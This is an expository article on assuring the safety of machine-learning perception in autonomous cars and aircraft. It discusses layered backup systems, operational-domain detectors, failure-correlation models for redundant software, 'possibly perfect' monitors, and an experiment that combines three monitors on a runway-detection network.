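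For example, a vehicle the system has been tracking may suddenly vanish. The slower process might infer that an undetected white truck has moved in front of it against a background of clouds, and the car could then take precautions such as changing lanes. Bloomfield and Rushby based this scenario on a 2020 Tesla crash in Taiwan. Predictive processing is a consistency check over time, so it may still miss an error that fits the model's predictions. Bloomfield and Rushby claim only modest confidence in it, and all three designs they recommend include an assured backup.

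### Making the backup's work rare

Nuclear power stations use a similar arrangement. An operational control system runs the plant efficiently, and a limitation system intervenes to keep the plant within a safe range without stopping it. If the plant violates its safety limits anyway, a shutdown system stops the reactor. Bloomfield and Rushby explain that only the shutdown system has to meet the plant's full safety target. The limitation system is still worth having because emergency shutdowns are disruptive and expensive, and the system almost certainly makes them rarer.

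Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Models are Central to AI Assurance*, apply this to a car. The main system classifies an object ahead as a cardboard box and prepares to drive over it. The backup cannot identify the object, so it would brake hard when the car got close. A middle layer with its own learned perception could detect the unidentified object earlier and have the car change lanes, so the backup would have no reason to brake.

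The middle layer therefore only has to make emergency stops rare enough for passengers and other drivers to tolerate. This is a much weaker claim than that the car is safe, and much easier to test. Suppose people would accept one emergency stop in 1,000 hours of driving. Driving for about 3,000 hours without one would show with 95% confidence that the rate was low enough. One target that Bloomfield and Rushby consider for fatal accidents is about one in 10 million hours, which would take 30 million hours to demonstrate in the same way.

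Engineers can also count emergency stops without ground truth, because the backup can record each one. They would need ground truth to count the hazards the backup missed, but that count is part of assuring the backup itself.

The comparison with nuclear power has limits. *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks*, a 2024 paper on AI in general, regards the nuclear industry as a useful model but notes that AI systems and the ways they fail are much more varied. A reactor's protection system can also measure quantities such as temperature and pressure directly, whereas a car's backup has to detect obstacles. Even in a reactor, shutting down may not be enough. At Fukushima in 2011, the operating reactors shut down after the earthquake but overheated when the tsunami knocked out the power for their cooling.

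### When a better driver makes the car less safe

Making emergencies rarer helps only if the backup can handle those that remain. Terrosi, Strigini and Bondavalli (2022), in *Impact of Machine Learning on Safety Monitors*, tested this in a simulated city, using a car driven by a neural network. A separate emergency brake used laser data and no machine learning. They saved five versions of the network at successive stages of training and ran each on the same 2,400 trips. They then replayed the trips with the brake active to see which crashes it would have prevented.

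The table compares two of the versions in traffic with twice the usual number of vehicles.

| | Second version | Fifth version |
|---|---|---|
| Crashes per kilometre without the brake | 0.69 | 0.51 |
| Share of crashes the brake prevented | 75% | 60% |
| Crashes per kilometre with the brake | 0.17 | 0.20 |

The fifth version crashed 26% less often than the second without the brake but 18% more often with it, because it had more crashes of the kind that the brake could not prevent.

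Terrosi and colleagues present this as proof that the effect can occur, not as an estimate of how common it is. Their car was far too dangerous for a real road, and the experiment did not allow the brake to cause crashes. They conclude that developers must test the network and the monitor together whenever the network changes. Adding a middle layer could have a similar effect, because a layer that makes the car change lanes creates situations that would not otherwise have occurred. If the layer only removed some emergencies and left the others unchanged, it could not increase the number of crashes.

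The risk depends on what kind of assurance the backup has. An average success rate, such as the 75% in the table, applies only to a particular mix of emergencies, and retraining the network can change that mix. The guarantee for *Perception Simplex* covers every obstacle that meets its stated conditions, as long as the car stays below the calculated speed. Retraining does not weaken such a guarantee, though the car may encounter hazards outside it more often.

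### What an emergency brake leaves out

Automatic emergency braking is the most familiar example of a possible backup. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) consider it feasible to assure such a system strongly for a narrow task, such as preventing forward collisions on highways below 80 miles per hour. The system needs only a simple sensor, such as radar, and control rules based on how the vehicle moves. Existing systems that use machine learning to detect obstacles would not count as conventionally assured.

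IIHS's *Automakers meet final goal of automatic braking commitment* (2026) reports that 20 manufacturers have fulfilled a voluntary commitment to install automatic emergency braking on nearly all vehicles up to 10,000 pounds sold in the United States. A stricter federal standard, which includes tests at up to 90 miles per hour for vehicles ahead and 45 for pedestrians, was due to apply from September 2029. *Feds Want to Delay Critical Automatic Emergency Braking Tech in New Cars* (Perez, 2026) reports that regulators proposed in November to delay the standard until September 2031 because the technology had progressed less than expected.

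Bloomfield and Rushby list several objections to relying on such a brake. It may respond to a false alarm, or to a real obstacle that the main system was about to steer around. It may brake hard where slowing down earlier would have been enough, which may cause a rear-end collision. It also does nothing about most other hazards. Their report cites a study that sorted 5.9 million accidents involving human drivers into 37 categories. Some hazards don't involve a collision. San Francisco, for example, has reported dozens of cases in which robotaxis interfered with emergency responders.

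The main system also has to allow for the backup's reactions. If a safe manoeuvre is likely to trigger the emergency brake, the main system has to choose another. Engineers therefore have to design the layers together, while keeping them different enough that they do not all fail for the same reason.

One could reply that the backup does not need to distinguish 37 kinds of accident, because at the last second a car can do little except brake or swerve. Bloomfield and Rushby accept this argument only if engineers can assure that the guard will always select and carry out the right response. Such assurance is plausible for a guard that only brakes, but a guard that may swerve must also detect whether the next lane is clear.

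### A separate guard for each set of conditions

Another way to make backups less crude is to use several, each for a narrow part of the operational design domain. In slow traffic, one guard might combine radar with emergency braking. On a highway, another might use cameras and conventional image processing to look further ahead, and reduce the car's speed instead of stopping it. Bloomfield and Rushby call these narrow domains micro-ODDs, a term from Koopman, Osyk and Weast's *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World* (2019), which uses them to calculate safe distances between cars.

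If two cars are travelling at the same speed v, the rear car can avoid a collision when the gap is at least

d = vρ + aρ²/2 + (v + aρ)²/(2b) − v²/(2B)

Here ρ is the rear car's response time and a is its acceleration before it responds. The rear car can brake at a rate of at least b, and the front car at no more than B. (Koopman and colleagues add a correction for some cases in which the rear car has the better brakes.)

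At 25 metres per second, with a response time of half a second, the required gap depends on how hard each car can brake. If the front car can brake at up to 1 g (the acceleration due to gravity) and the rear car at no less than 0.6 g, 40.5 metres is enough. If the rear car is on ice and may manage only 0.05 g, the gap has to be 695 metres. A single rule that was safe in all conditions would require the longer gap even on a dry summer day. With separate domains, engineers can prove that a suitable gap is safe for each one, and a detector selects the domain that applies.

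If the detector selects the dry domain when the rear car is on ice, that car follows at 40.5 metres. If the front car still has good grip and brakes at 1 g, the rear car may hit it at about 25 metres per second, the speed at which both were originally travelling. The proof for each domain would still be valid, but the car would have relied on the wrong one.

### Whether the detector has the same problem

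Koopman and colleagues anticipate the objection that they are "just shuffling uncertainty around". They agree that the uncertainty remains, but argue that it is easier to handle once engineers have confined it to the choice of domain.

This choice may not be easy. Dario and colleagues point out that developers mostly use machine learning because they cannot fully specify the operating domain. *Supporting Safe Decision Making Through Holistic System-Level Representations & Monitoring* (2020) adds that almost anything can happen on a road, so the boundaries of a domain remain uncertain even after engineers have written them down. The system may also have a wrong description of its domain, and according to *Grand Challenges in the Verification of Autonomous Systems* (2024), existing monitors were not designed to distinguish this from a system that has left a correctly described domain.

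Bloomfield and Rushby reply that the detector's task "seems to be rather simple". In their 2024 paper they expected the detector to need machine learning, but in the later report they think conventional software could conceivably do the job. Neither publication includes a test. Other researchers have developed learned detectors, such as the one in *Runtime Monitors for Operational Design Domains of Black-Box ML-Models*, which predicts from a series of observations whether a system is about to leave its domain.

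Luque-Cerpa, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Contextual Runtime Monitors for Safe AI-Based Autonomy*, study a similar selector, which chooses among several learned controllers according to conditions such as the weather and time of day. If it predicts that none of them will be safe enough, it switches to a verified fail-safe controller. They could not derive the selector directly from the safety specification, because the specification covers events such as leaving the lane, while the selector receives only a description of the conditions. They had to train it on trials that recorded whether a controller broke a safety rule under given conditions.

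The selector estimates each controller's probability of breaking a rule as σ(θ·ξ), where ξ is a list of numbers describing the conditions, θ is a list of learned weights for that controller, and σ turns their dot product into a probability. It then chooses the controller with the lowest probability. In two simulated driving scenarios, the selector improved safety and performance compared with methods that ignored the conditions.

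Luque-Cerpa and colleagues also prove a limit on how much worse the learned choice can be than the best available one. For example, if the limit is one percentage point and the best controller fails 5% of the time in fog, the chosen controller fails at most 6% of the time. The theorem assumes that the formula describes the real probabilities, and the selector still needs a correct description of the weather.

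Engineers can choose what a detector has to distinguish, which gives it an important advantage over general perception. Koopman and colleagues recommend separate domains only where the car can observe the difference or estimate it reliably. For instance, a map and a satellite receiver may be enough to identify a highway. Engineers can also make the detector cautious. In freezing weather after recent rain, it could select the icy domain even if nobody has observed any ice.

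The difficulty remains for conditions the car cannot sense in advance. A weather service might report the average state of a road, but braking depends on the surface under each tyre. Koopman and colleagues suggest that cars could test their brakes from time to time, although this would not reveal a patch of ice further ahead. The cautious domain would then have to cover every road where ice is possible, so the car would often drive more slowly than necessary.

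Selecting one guard may also mean switching off another. If the detector mistakes a city street for a highway, it could disable the guard the car needs. Engineers who cannot assure the detector could leave all the guards active, but Bloomfield and Rushby warn that this may cause too many false alarms.

The specification problem has therefore moved to the detector, but it can be much smaller there. To show this for a particular car, engineers would have to list the domains, show that the sensors can distinguish them, and measure how often the detector selects a less cautious domain than it should.

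### Changing the mission

Engineers can also make the guard's task easier by changing what the machine has to do. Bloomfield and Rushby give the example of an autonomous shuttle bus. It needs sophisticated perception to deal with cars and pedestrians on a public road, but a simple obstacle detector may be enough on its own isolated track, where almost any large object in its path is a reason to stop. However, the operator must pay for the track, and the bus can run only there.

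A less drastic option is to begin with vehicles that drive very slowly. Koopman and colleagues suggest limiting cars to less than 20 kilometres per hour in many conditions, because at that speed they can stop quickly and a collision with a pedestrian is less likely to be fatal. Engineers could allow higher speeds in each domain as they validate it.

### Checking assumptions after the fact

After a drive, engineers can check many assumptions that they could not check during it. They can replay the recordings, use views from when the car was closer to an object, and have people label what was there. This gives them ground truth, or a good approximation of it, but too late to prevent an accident on that drive.

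UL 4600, a safety standard for autonomous products, requires developers to use safety performance indicators for this purpose. *Towards an Argument Pattern for the Use of Safety Performance Indicators* (Ratiu, Rohlinger and colleagues, 2024) explains that each indicator compares a measured quantity with a threshold and is linked to a claim in the safety argument. If the measurement crosses the threshold, the claim is false. Bloomfield and Rushby give the example of a claim that a car will stay at least one metre from pedestrians. Repeated violations by one car may mean it has a dirty sensor, while violations across the fleet suggest a fault in the design or the safety argument.

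Some indicators record harm that has already happened, such as crashes, while others give early warning. UL 4600 does not allow developers to rely on crash records alone. *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment* (2020) likewise argues that developers must respond to near misses and not wait for several fatal crashes before fixing a car they suspect is unsafe.

Ratiu and colleagues treat unexpected activations of a fail-safe as an early warning, so developers can track them to test the claim that the backup will seldom act. Suppose 1,000 cars each drive 10 hours a day, and the claimed rate is one emergency stop in 1,000 hours. The fleet should then have about 10 stops a day. If the rate doubled, it would have about 20. At the claimed rate, 20 or more stops would occur by chance on only about one day in 300. Engineers could notice the change almost immediately and reduce the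 cars' speed or restrict where they drive. At a rate of one fatal accident in 10 million hours, the same fleet would have one about every three years, and a doubling could go unnoticed for much longer.

A claim can also be false without the indicator showing it. A car that measures its distance from pedestrians with its own perception system will record no violation when it passes close to a pedestrian it failed to detect. Developers can find such cases by having people label a random sample of recordings, or by analysing the recordings with a different sensor. Ratiu and colleagues also propose indicators that check the other indicators, for example by flagging any accident that occurred without an earlier warning. They acknowledge that even a correct warning may leave too little time to respond.

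## How much safety several imperfect monitors add

Jackson and colleagues came close to arguing that a monitor nobody can verify adds no confidence in a system's safety. Engineers often hope to gain much more confidence by combining several such monitors. If a network and a separate check each fail once in 10,000 demands, both will fail together once in 100 million demands if their failures are independent, and more often if they tend to fail on the same inputs.

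### Failures on the same inputs

Multiplying the two rates is correct only if the failures are statistically independent, so that a failure of one system does not make a failure of the other more likely. Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, explain why this is unlikely even when two teams write their programs without communicating. Some inputs are harder than others. Let θ(x), the difficulty of input x, be the probability that a program written for the task fails on x. If the teams work separately, both programs fail on x with probability θ(x)². Averaging over all inputs, according to how often each occurs, gives

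P(both fail) = E[θ²] = (E[θ])² + Var(θ)

Here E is the average and Var is the variance, which measures how much the difficulty differs between inputs. The term (E[θ])² is the hoped-for product, one in 100 million. The variance is never negative, and it is zero only if every input is equally difficult.

Suppose all failures occur on 1% of inputs, such as images taken facing a low sun, and each system independently fails on 1% of those. Each system then fails on 0.01 × 0.01 of all inputs, or one in 10,000. Both fail together on 0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01, or one in a million. This is 100 times more often than if their failures were independent across all inputs, but still 100 times less often than each system fails. If the failures were instead concentrated on one input in 10,000, and both systems always failed there, the second system would add nothing.

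Developers can try to make the difficult inputs differ by using different methods for each system. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extend the model to this case by giving each method its own difficulty function:

P(both fail) = E[θ_A] × E[θ_B] + Cov(θ_A, θ_B)

The covariance, Cov, is positive if the same inputs tend to be hard for both methods. It is negative if inputs that are hard for one tend to be easy for the other, and joint failures are then rarer than if the methods failed independently. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001), in *Modelling software design diversity*, doubt that anyone could currently justify assuming a negative covariance for a real system. They also warn that using different sensors or physical principles does not guarantee independent design faults.

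The same formula applies to a monitor if θ_B(x) is the probability that it would accept a wrong output on x. Suppose it would accept 5% of wrong outputs in clear weather and 80% in fog, and that 1% of images are foggy. Its average miss rate is about 6%. If the network fails once in 10,000 images, multiplying the two rates gives about six undetected errors per million images. But if all the network's errors occur in fog, there are 80 per million. Engineers therefore have to measure a monitor on the errors the network actually makes.

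Experiments with conventional software suggest that redundant versions tend to fail together but can still improve reliability. John Knight and Nancy Leveson collected 27 versions of one program and ran each on a million test cases. The versions failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. But Littlewood and colleagues report that groups of three versions, voting by majority, were on average about ten times as reliable as single versions, although some groups were considerably less reliable than some single versions. In another experiment, a program with an acceptance test and a backup version avoided about 70% of the failures that the main program would have had alone.

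Eckhardt and Lee consider a hypothetical task in which no input causes more than 10% of programs to fail and about 99% of inputs cause no failures. A majority vote of five programs would fail about 100 times less often than a single program, but if the programs failed independently, it would fail more than 100,000 times less often. If some inputs cause more than half of all programs to fail, adding voters can eventually make the system less reliable. By contrast, adding a monitor that can only reject outputs never increases the number of wrong outputs accepted, though it can increase the number of correct outputs rejected.

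### A monitor that may be perfect

Covariance is hard to measure, but in one special case engineers do not need to know it. The Sizewell B nuclear power station in Britain has two protection systems, either of which can shut down the reactor. The main one has about 100,000 lines of code, and its developers had to show that it would fail no more than once in 1,000 demands. The other is hard-wired and so simple that it might have no design faults.

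Littlewood and Rushby (2012), in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, work out what such a simple system adds. They call it "possibly perfect", meaning that it may be free of any fault that could ever cause a critical failure. Let p_A be the probability that the main system fails on a demand, and p_B the probability that the simple one is imperfect. For both to fail, the main system must fail and the simple one must be imperfect. Littlewood and Rushby make the worst-case assumption that an imperfect backup fails every time the main system does. Whether the backup is perfect is a fixed fact about its design, so it does not depend on which demand occurs, and the probabilities can be multiplied:

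P(both fail) ≤ p_A × p_B

The same reasoning covers a monitor that watches a continuously running system, with a failure rate in place of p_A. If the main system fails once in 10,000 hours and engineers are 99% confident that the monitor is perfect, undetected failures occur at most once in a million hours on average. This average combines a 99% chance that the monitor catches every failure with a 1% chance that, in the worst case, it catches none.

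Littlewood and Rushby add a separate term for causes that affect both systems, such as a shared sensor or a misunderstood requirement, because the bound does not cover them. For two protection systems, they consider plausible a probability of 1 in 100,000 for common causes, 1 in 1,000 for a failure of the main system and 1 in 100 for an imperfect backup. The total is then about 2 in 100,000, half of it from common causes. Further proof that the backup is perfect could therefore lower the total by at most half.

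Engineers also have to estimate p_A and p_B, and these estimates may be linked. If the main system fails in testing, they may wonder whether its developers misunderstood the requirements, and so lose confidence in the backup too. In *Modelling the probability of failure on demand*, Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues treat this dependence between beliefs as a problem that remains even after dependence between the failures has been dealt with. Littlewood and Rushby describe one way around it: "multiply the claims and add the doubts". If engineers are 95% confident that p_A is below 1 in 10,000 and 90% confident that p_B is too, they can be at least 85% confident that the joint rate is below 1 in 100 million.

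### What the monitor is perfect at

A monitor can be perfect only at checking a stated property. A proof can show that its code raises an alarm whenever a measurement exceeds a limit, but not that the limit separates dangerous situations from safe ones.

Littlewood and Rushby give the example of American Airlines Flight 903, an Airbus A300 that stalled several times in May 1997. A monitor checked for faults in the system that carried data between instruments. It treated any roll faster than 40 degrees per second as implausible and therefore as evidence of a fault. The aircraft really was rolling that fast, so the monitor triggered a reset, as specified, and the pilots' main instrument displays went blank while they were trying to recover.

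How well a property matches the event it is meant to detect can vary from one demand to the next. Littlewood and Rushby therefore say that engineers should describe this match by its reliability and reserve "perfection" for the monitor's design. Let m be the share of the network's failures that do not violate the monitored property. An undetected failure then requires either such a failure or an imperfect monitor, so

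P(undetected failure) ≤ p_A × (m + p_B)

Suppose the network fails once in 10,000 images, engineers are 99.9% confident in the monitor's code, and half of the network's failures still satisfy the property the monitor checks. The bound is then about 5 in 100,000. Complete certainty about the code would hardly lower it, because m (0.5) is 500 times as large as p_B (0.001).

Alternatively, engineers could define a perfect monitor as one that catches every perception failure. p_B would then include m, but they could give p_B a low value only if they had reason to believe that the monitored property covers every failure. That requires the specification nobody has been able to write. A single missed failure in testing would show that the monitor was imperfect, so they would have to set p_B to 1, and the bound would be the same as it would be without the monitor.

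The choice of property therefore matters more than the proof. Engineers can describe much of what a check for a clear road leaves out, but they cannot say which failures a box around neuron values will miss. They can still estimate m for the box by running the network and the monitor on labelled images.

### Three monitors on a runway detector

Dario and colleagues tried this with a network that finds runways in images of landing approaches. They further trained YOLOv5-n, a small general-purpose object detector, on 6,410 synthetic images of 22 runways, with 1,458 images of five others for validation. They tested it on 2,212 synthetic images of 79 new runways.

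They combined one monitor of each of three types:

- The position monitor checks whether the aircraft is within a specified range of positions and angles, for example no more than 3 nautical miles from the runway. Its inputs came from the image records, which stood in for GPS and inertial sensors.
- The image monitor measures brightness, saturation, entropy (roughly, how varied the pixel values are) and the amount of edges. It rejects an image if any of these is extreme compared with the training images.
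- The box monitor checks whether the network's internal values for each detection lie within ranges recorded from correct detections.

An image counted as wrong if, under the strict 70% overlap rule described earlier, the network missed the runway or reported one where there was none. Dario and colleagues measured three shares of all test images: the safety gain (wrong and rejected), the residual hazard (wrong and accepted), and the availability cost (correct but rejected). The table gives the last two and the error rate among accepted images, which can be calculated from the three shares.

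| Monitors | Wrong and accepted | Correct but rejected | Error rate among accepted images |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20.2% | 0% | 20.2% |
| Position | 15.6% | 15.9% | 19.6% |
| Image | 16.1% | 15.0% | 19.9% |
| Box | 16.2% | 6.6% | 18.1% |
| Position and image | 12.7% | 27.5% | 19.5% |
| Position and box | 12.7% | 20.3% | 17.6% |
| Image and box | 13.1% | 20.2% | 18.0% |
| All three | 10.5% | 31.1% | 17.7% |

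(The figure of 20.2% does not quite fit the detector's published recall. Each image contains one runway and the network found 78.1% of them, so at least 21.9% of the images should count as wrong.)

Together, the monitors roughly halved the number of undetected errors. If they had missed errors independently of one another, the expected share would be

0.202 × (0.156/0.202) × (0.161/0.202) × (0.162/0.202) ≈ 0.100

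The observed share was 0.105, which differs from the prediction by about 12 images out of 2,212 and could easily be chance. Each pair of monitors also came within half a percentage point of the prediction. Dario and colleagues conclude that the three types of monitor complement each other.

This result is less impressive than it seems, because monitors that raised alarms at random would also miss errors independently. The three monitors together rejected 48% of the wrong images, but also 39% of the correct ones. Rejecting the same number of images at random would have reduced undetected errors from 20.2% to 12.0%, which is most of the improvement the monitors achieved. Only the box monitor was clearly better than chance on its own, rejecting 20% of wrong images and 8% of correct ones.

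Whether halving the undetected errors is worthwhile depends on what happens after a rejection. If the aircraft can safely do without the reading, the relevant figure is the share of all images with an undetected error, which fell from 20.2% to 10.5%. Even then, the monitors are worth using only if an undetected error does more than about three times as much harm as a needless rejection, since they caused 3.2 needless rejections for every error they caught. If the aircraft has to wait for an accepted image and then act on it, the error rate among accepted images matters more, and that fell only from 20.2% to 17.7%.

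Some of the needless rejections are arguably not mistakes, because the position monitor is supposed to reject images from outside the specified range even if the network handles them correctly. About a fifth of the test images were outside that range. An aircraft on a normal approach would probably be outside it much less often, so the monitor would catch fewer errors and make fewer needless rejections.

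With better monitors, the safety claim would also depend more on whether their misses were close to independent. Each of these three monitors missed about 80% of errors, so the combined miss rate would have been about 49% under independence and no more than 77% if they had all missed the same errors. If each monitor missed only 1% of errors, the combined miss rate would be one in a million under independence, but one in 100 if they all missed the same errors.

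### Fog, blur and noise

Dario and colleagues then altered the test images in five ways, each at three levels of severity. The recorded positions stayed the same, so this tested only the image and box monitors. The table shows some results for the two combined.

| Change to the images | Wrong without monitors | Wrong and accepted | Correct but rejected | Error rate among accepted images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
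| None | 20.2% | 13.1% | 20.2% | 18% |
| Mild fog | 24.2% | 12.6% | 35.1% | 24% |
| Severe fog | 29.3% | 0.9% | 67.2% | About 20% |
| Medium frosted blur | 38.6% | 27.5% | 21.4% | 41% |
| Mild noise | 31.9% | 0.0% | 67.9% | Almost none accepted |

Under mild noise, the monitors let no errors through, but only because they rejected nearly every image, including the two-thirds that the network read correctly. Dario and colleagues consider a high rejection rate acceptable for such images because they are rare in practice. The result for frosted blur is more worrying, because the monitors rejected a smaller share of the misread images than of the correctly read ones. An accepted image was therefore slightly more likely to be misread than an image chosen at random.

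The box monitor was especially misleading in severe noise, where it rejected 6% of the images the network got wrong and 46% of those it got right. This is probably because the monitor examines the values behind each detection. If noise hides the runway and the network detects nothing, the monitor has nothing to check and accepts the image.

The two monitors still greatly improved the worst results. Without them, the highest error rate across the 15 altered sets was 81.6%, in severe noise. With them, the highest share of undetected errors was 27.5%, in medium frosted blur. Monitors that contribute little in ordinary conditions may therefore be useful against large changes, if the aircraft has a safe alternative when they reject almost everything. Dario and colleagues judge that the monitors currently reject too many images for safety-critical systems.

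### From a test set to a rate in operation

The runway experiment measured a reduction in undetected errors on particular images. Bloomfield and Rushby welcome recent work that makes AI more reliable, but say that it "does not amount to assurance" without a justified limit on failures. To justify such a limit from test results, engineers need evidence that the results will hold beyond the images tested.

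To predict how many errors the monitors will miss, engineers have to know how often each kind of input will occur. Littlewood and colleagues explain that tests can predict a failure rate only if inputs occur in the same proportions in testing as in operation, and that results from one environment do not give the rate in another. Suppose an airport's images are like the unaltered test images 90% of the time and have medium frosted blur the other 10%. With the image and box monitors, the expected share of undetected errors is 0.9 × 13.1% + 0.1 × 27.5%, or about 14.5%. An engineer who knows only that conditions will be among those tested can claim only that the share will be at most 27.5%. If other conditions may occur, these tests give no upper limit.

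Rare conditions are a particular problem. On his page at SRI, the research institute where he worked on assurance, Rushby mentions a set of driving scenarios in which 26 cases covered half of all pedestrian accidents and 5,287 covered the other half. A test set could therefore include all the common cases and still provide little evidence about many of the remaining accidents.

Engineers also need enough perception failures to measure how many the monitor misses. To show with 95% confidence that it misses fewer than a tenth, they would need it to catch about 29 independent failures without missing any. If perception fails once in 10,000 uses, they would have to label about 290,000 uses to find 29 failures. Showing directly that undetected failures occur less than once in 100,000 uses would take about 300,000 uses with no undetected failure. Testing the monitor separately therefore saves almost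 no labeling if engineers have to wait for failures to occur naturally.

They can save time by provoking failures in a simulator or collecting them from earlier recordings, but then they have to show that these failures resemble those that will occur in operation. That evidence could justify claiming a tenfold reduction even for a monitor whose correct behaviour they cannot specify. Such a monitor can therefore add some assurance, contrary to Jackson and colleagues' stronger conclusion.

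The evidence also applies only to the network and monitor tested together, because retraining the network can change the monitor's miss rate. Terrosi and colleagues found this with an emergency brake.

Even a modest reliability claim requires a lot of testing. According to Littlewood and colleagues, 99% confidence in a failure rate below 1 in 1,000 demands takes about 4,600 demands without a failure, and a rate below 1 in 10,000 takes about 46,000. The developers of Sizewell B's main protection system completed a test of this kind, and they could determine whether the system had responded correctly to each demand. But for camera images, engineers have to get the right answers from surveys or human labels.

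With strong prior confidence in the design, a period of failure-free operation supports about ten times as much future use, by the calculation described earlier. Rushby notes that without such confidence, engineers can barely expect another failure-free period of the same length. An operator that began with 1,000 failure-free hours and extended use only as far as the evidence allowed would reach a million hours in about three stages with that confidence and about ten without it.
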